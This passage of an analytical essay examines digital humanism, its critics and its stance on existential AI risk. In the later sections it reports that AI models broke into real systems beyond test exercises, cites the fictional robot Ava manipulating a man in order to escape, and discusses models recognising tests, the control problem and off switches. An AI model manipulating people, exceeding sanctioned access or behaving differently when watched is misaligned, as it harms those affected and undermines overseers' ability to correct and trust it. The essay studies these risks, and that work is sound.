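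Their case is much stronger against Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld than against the manifesto. The manifesto mentions neither blood ties nor having children, and they credit it with recognising co-evolution. They object to its statement that digital technologies are "questioning our understanding of what it means to be human" because they read it as implying that people share such an understanding, but it can just as well mean that the understanding is now in doubt. They also treat the German phrase "leave the church in the village" as a sign of conservatism, although it is an everyday idiom for not getting carried away.

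A more serious difficulty is that showing that a value has a history does not show that it is wrong. Lucci and Osti recommend "techno-Luddite" politics, in which people learn how their machines work and sometimes sabotage those that oppress them. They too need a standard for telling which machines oppress people, and they appeal to one when they write of exploitation and domination. They themselves conclude that digital humanism is "probably necessary" once its hidden assumptions are cleared away.

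### Europe and capitalism

The charge of Eurocentrism is unsurprising, given where the manifesto's authors worked. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object that the movement treats "human values" as universal because it treats humanity as one uniform group. In *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, the editors had already written that digital humanism "certainly has no supremacy or colonial mission" and criticises colonial tendencies in today's technology. This defends the movement's motives but doesn't answer the objection, since well-meaning people can also mistake their own values for everyone's.

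Prem takes the criticism more seriously. He accepts that traditional humanists often had the European white academic man in mind, and that a few parts of the world now export technology designed around their own values. He wants other cultures and feminist positions to influence what designers aim for. He even accepts that a society may sometimes have to limit a technology for cultural reasons.

The media theorist Christian Fuchs blames the economy and, as Coeckelbergh notes, questions the capitalist system itself. The reasoning is that companies in this system must grow, and those that make money from attention and personal data grow by taking more of both. On this view, surveillance and monopoly are normal results of the system, and good values among designers will not change that. *What Is Digital Humanism?* (Fuchs, 2022) proposes a "Radical Digital Humanism" and calls on all humanists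 to cooperate against new fascisms.

The manifesto proposes to remedy monopoly by restoring competition, which Buongiorno and Chiaramonte consider a neoliberal answer to a neoliberal problem. If two social networks replaced one, both would still sell their users' attention, and competition might push each to hold users for longer. Lee, whom they criticise as neoliberal, has much the same doubt about breaking up monopolies. Sutanto, in *Kritische Anmerkungen zum Digitalen Humanismus*, also sets the debate in the context of capitalist competition but draws the milder conclusion that this competition makes a media ethics necessary.

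Capitalism can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese rules on chatbots serve political control more than profit, and a state that owned every platform could watch its citizens even more closely. Digital humanists also have a practical reason not to follow Fuchs. Prem describes the movement as often liberal or social democratic, occasionally "mildly Marxist" and at times conservative, and so above party lines. Foreign ministers could sign a declaration in the name of such a movement, but they would hardly have signed one against capitalism. Prem comes somewhat closer to Fuchs when he suggests that technology for the common good may need public money, because private investors must consider commercial success.

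### Is digital humanism already posthumanist?

Prem's general answer to these critics is that digital humanism is itself a critical posthumanism, not an attempt to revive a Renaissance ideal. This works well against the older complaints about humanism, but less well against Coeckelbergh and against Lucci and Osti, because Prem keeps a boundary between people and machines. He admits that there is an "inherent paradox" in digital humanists reserving a special place for people when computing rests on the idea that rules and numbers can model practically everything, including living beings. He suggests that researchers may need a more relational view of what it means to be human, which is close to what Lucci and Osti propose. If he fully adopted this view, he would have to give up the boundary.

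The answer weakens some of the manifesto's universal claims more than others. *What is digital humanism?*, a post on Mark Carrigan's website, distinguishes cultural humanism, roughly one culture's ideal of a good human life, from ontological humanism, the view that something is distinctive about being human. The post largely shares the posthumanist critique of cultural humanism but treats ontological humanism as necessary for any effective criticism. Prem could take the same position. People can agree that nobody should lose a home because of an unexplained score without agreeing on how to live, so a claim to universal human rights can withstand the criticism. The manifesto's broader appeal to "human values" is harder to defend because it assumes an agreement that people have yet to reach.

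Prem supports universal rights and also allows limits on technology for cultural reasons, but he does not resolve the conflict between the two. A government might, for example, give a cultural reason for stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square. The rights are universal only if they take priority over culture, and then other cultures can influence only the details. The manifesto's reference to human rights suggests that rights should take priority, and digital humanists would have a stronger position if they admitted that this limits their openness to other cultures.

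Somebody still has to decide which values beyond basic rights technology should serve. Striano (2024) proposes a bottom-up digital humanism that draws out the values of the people a technology affects and negotiates between those values. Mitra and colleagues warn that such exercises often fail, since the participants may resemble the researchers and the technologists usually keep the power to reject what participants propose. They would instead leave platforms unfinished so that marginalised communities can rebuild them for their own purposes. This would give those communities real power, but well-organised groups that want to exclude them could rebuild the platforms too.

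## Digital humanists on the risks of advanced AI

The Vienna Manifesto did not mention superintelligence, and digital humanists have since disagreed about how much it should worry them. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. The Digital Humanism Initiative has treated both as less urgent than the damage AI may do to democracy. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, like Prem, focus on explaining why machines are not persons. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wrote for *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, thinks anyone who accepts the manifesto's central demand has to solve the control problem.

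### Present dangers first

The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) published a statement on ChatGPT in March, a few months after its release. Its members objected that companies were running a "huge ongoing field experiment" on the public without asking for consent. They worried most about power. Training such a system costs so much that only a few companies and governments can afford it, and universities were already falling behind. Companies that own the tools can also turn economic power into political power, because their platforms let them nudge and polarise public opinion. Many democracies were already weak. The Initiative concluded that AI of this kind must be a public good under democratic control. It called for regulation, a better-informed public, and academic researchers who could set their own direction. It also welcomed AI that assists people in translation or drug discovery,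 but feared that pupils who use chatbots as a shortcut might never develop the skills to do the work themselves.

A second statement followed a meeting in Vienna that July, which the Digital Humanism Initiative organised with the Institute for Human Sciences and a Bard College network named after the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, according to the Initiative's *Digital Humanism Summit* (2023). In it, the Initiative wrote that concern about generative AI as an existential threat "should not distract us from the immediate dangers at hand". It argued that social media algorithms already spread false news because anger is profitable, and that generative AI would add forged speeches and simulated citizens who tell each voter why they love one candidate or hate another. It expected people to lose any common picture of the world rather than settle on one lie. They would distrust every institution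 and then look for an ideology that makes sense of the chaos. Arendt had described a similar path from loneliness to totalitarianism.

The Initiative wanted governments to discuss democracy and the power of large companies whenever they met about AI. It called for individuals to be liable when they use AI to subvert democratic debate, and for lawmakers to remove or reform legal shields such as Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Its demand that the public's voice "must be at the table" came from an invitation-only meeting, and it promised to organise citizens' assemblies to meet that demand.

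The statement mentioned coming elections in the United States, South Africa, Taiwan and the European Union, but it did not explain how to check afterwards whether the forecast had come true. One test would be to ask supporters of rival parties, before and after an election, whether they agree on basic facts. This would be better than counting forgeries, because a forged speech adds to the count even if voters believe the correction and their common world survives. Counting would also miss cases where a candidate dismisses a genuine recording as a fake and half the voters believe him, which is exactly the harm the Initiative feared. Even with the survey, researchers would have to separate the effect of generative AI from that of social media, which the Initiative itself blamed for much of the damage.

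### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

The sentence about distraction gives advice that someone who fears extinction could accept. Many critics of existential risk make a stronger claim, that such fear does draw attention away from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

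Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, so the fear need not have caused the investment. Their best evidence is that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If fear of extinction had dominated politics, he would have been expected to do the opposite. However, this is the record of only one governor. Uuk, a co-author, also has a side in the dispute, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

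Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. The strongest evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance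 after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about biased software, at least during a survey. Institutions may be different, because people can worry about both problems but a limited budget has to be divided between them. If an agency with ten inspectors moves three of them to testing models for dangerous abilities, it has seven left to check hiring programs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, treats the distraction claim as contested because the experiments are evidence against it for individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

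The two concerns may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For example, a government whose citizens no longer believe official information would struggle to contain a pandemic or to negotiate an AI treaty that its parliament would accept. If this is right, even people concerned only with extinction have a reason to support the Initiative's work on democracy.

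### Machines without reasons of their own

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld approach the subject through the philosophy of action. A person acts for reasons and can weigh them. Someone's request is a reason to help, having made a promise is a reason to keep it, and a teacher has duties to her own pupils that she doesn't have to others. If the school catches fire while her own child is in the next classroom, her duties as a teacher and as a parent conflict, and there is no formula for deciding which comes first. They argue that software has no feelings, intentions or moral sense, so it has no reasons of its own to weigh and can at best simulate moral judgment. They expect that people will one day see the belief that programs really decide things and pursue goals as a modern form of animism, the attribution of souls to objects.

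A machine without feelings can still be dangerous, as an example used by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld shows. In the film *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava has no feelings but reads those of a young man, Caleb, well enough to make him believe that she loves him. He helps her escape, and she leaves him locked in to die. For Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, the scene shows that an AI can never be a reliable friend. It also illustrates what people who worry about the control problem fear. Ava is dangerous because she manipulates people effectively in pursuit of a goal, whether or not that goal counts philosophically as her own.

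Real cases have since shown that software can cause harm whether or not it understands what it is doing. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company also found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests by an outside partner. The instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration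 error had connected the models to the open internet.

The two authors also argue that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results rule out a program that fully simulates human judgment, which would bear on risk if true. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. To conclude that this limits computers but not people, one has to show that human reasoning escapes the limit, and people are neither reliably consistent nor able to recognise every mathematical truth. A machine could also harm people without matching them at everything, for example by breaking into computers.

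Prem discusses some of the same issues in his fifth principle, that machines are not people and that technology should not blur the difference. He applies it to writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect a super-AI to make human beings obsolete. He writes that digital humanists find this idea improbable, but also "completely alien", because it treats humanity as a stage to be overcome when human beings and their society are ends in themselves. He asks by what standard, if not a human one, replacing people could count as progress. This is a good reply to anyone who would welcome such a future, but it does nothing to prevent one that people don't want. If human beings are ends in themselves, even a small chance of losing them should matter a great deal.

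The principle does help with control in two more modest ways. It gives people a reason to avoid Caleb's mistake of trusting a machine because it seems to care about them. It also makes shutting a program down morally simple, because if the program is not a person, nobody wrongs it by doing so.

### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell starts from the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where the objective is clear. In the real world, people can rarely specify everything they care about, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it anyway. It may gather resources and prevent interference, because both help with almost any goal. Russell's present-day example is a program that selects social media posts. If its objective is clicks, it can get more of them by changing users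 so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Stuart Russell quotes the manifesto's demand that people shape technologies in accordance with human values, but thinks this is not enough. He argues that because people cannot fully state their values, they need machines that respond to those values whatever they turn out to be. He proposes three principles for such machines: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it is at first uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

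A machine's uncertainty about what people want matters most when someone tries to switch it off. Suppose a program can accept an offer on its owner's house. It calculates a 0.6 probability that she wants the sale, which would then be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she doesn't, which would make it worth −20. Selling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if she judges correctly, because she allows the good sale and stops the bad one. The program therefore best achieves its own objective by leaving her in charge. A machine with a fixed objective has no such incentive to leave people in charge, because being switched off would only stop it from reaching its goal.

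Owners make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whichever kind of sale it is, she blocks some good sales and allows some bad ones. Letting her decide is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This beats switching off only while *e* is below 3/7, about 43%. The limit falls quickly as the program becomes more confident that she wants the sale:

| Probability that she wants the sale | Value of selling without asking | Value of letting her decide | Letting her decide is best while she errs less than |
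|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% of the time |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |

In the last row, the program would overrule an owner who makes one mistake in twenty. She gains on average if its estimate is right, but if the program is confidently wrong, it sells a house she wanted to keep, despite her objection. The safety of the off switch therefore depends on how accurately the program estimates its own uncertainty. The switch also doesn't help if she approves whatever the program suggests, as people who work with automated advice tend to do. Letting her decide is then worth −2, the same as not asking.

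Russell lists further problems that he has not solved. A machine that serves many people must weigh their preferences against one another, including those of people who want to hurt others. Preferences also change, and a machine might learn to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. This is especially awkward for digital humanists because, if people and technology co-evolve, as the manifesto holds, the machine is helping to form the preferences that should guide it. Russell also admits that enforcement is difficult, since governments that cannot stop malware may not be able to stop someone from building a machine of the old kind.

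Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would have a different objection, because they reject optimisation wherever basic rights are at stake. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves a drowning man who has a 45% chance of survival and leaves a girl who has an 11% chance, although the man shouts at it to save her. They object that a decent society doesn't compare lives in this way. Russell's machine would at least treat the man's shouting as evidence of what people want. But it would still enter that evidence into a calculation in which rights can be outweighed, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have a stronger kind of right in mind.

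### Evidence on loss of control

Part of the Initiative's case against worrying about powerful machines is out of date. In March 2023 it described systems like ChatGPT as lacking reasoning and abstraction, with "very limited situation modelling". But a model that breaks into a computer network has to form a plan, test it and revise it when a step fails. The Initiative also claimed that such systems have no human understanding of what they write. That may still be true, but little follows from it about what they can do. The Initiative's argument about concentrated power does not depend on the machines being weak, and it becomes stronger as they improve.

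It is harder to establish whether people could lose control of current systems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about, meaning a tendency to pursue ends their developers never intended. It also acknowledged that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. The evaluation organisation METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on safeguards or training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected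 a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

A risk that is low because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe may not stay low. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", since nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either safety or doom.

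Digital humanists hold that people can shape technology, so one obvious answer for them is that people can decide not to build a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker has given the same advice about a doomsday computer. Swoboda and colleagues take this answer seriously for decisions made before a superintelligence exists. They have much less faith in later measures, such as cutting off its resources or shutting it down, because a machine better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them. Lee, who thinks people never controlled technology, would doubt the earlier decisions as well. The case for acting early therefore depends on people being able to steer technology collectively, as the movement has always said they can.

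### A stance that has barely moved

The movement has addressed the subject in Digital Humanism Initiative lectures, including a talk by the policy expert Marc Rotenberg on "red lines" in November 2025 and one by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, "The AI Race: Boom or Doom?", in March 2026. Its public demands have not changed. The initiative lists no statement on superintelligence or a pause among its activities from mid-2025 to October 2026. Its petition and its statement on American pressure both concern European digital law.

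Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to slow AI development soon. In 2023 the Initiative treated superintelligence as a distraction from the power of a few companies, but people at those companies are now discussing how fast to build it. The Initiative's demand for democratic control of AI gives it a reason to insist that they not make that decision alone.
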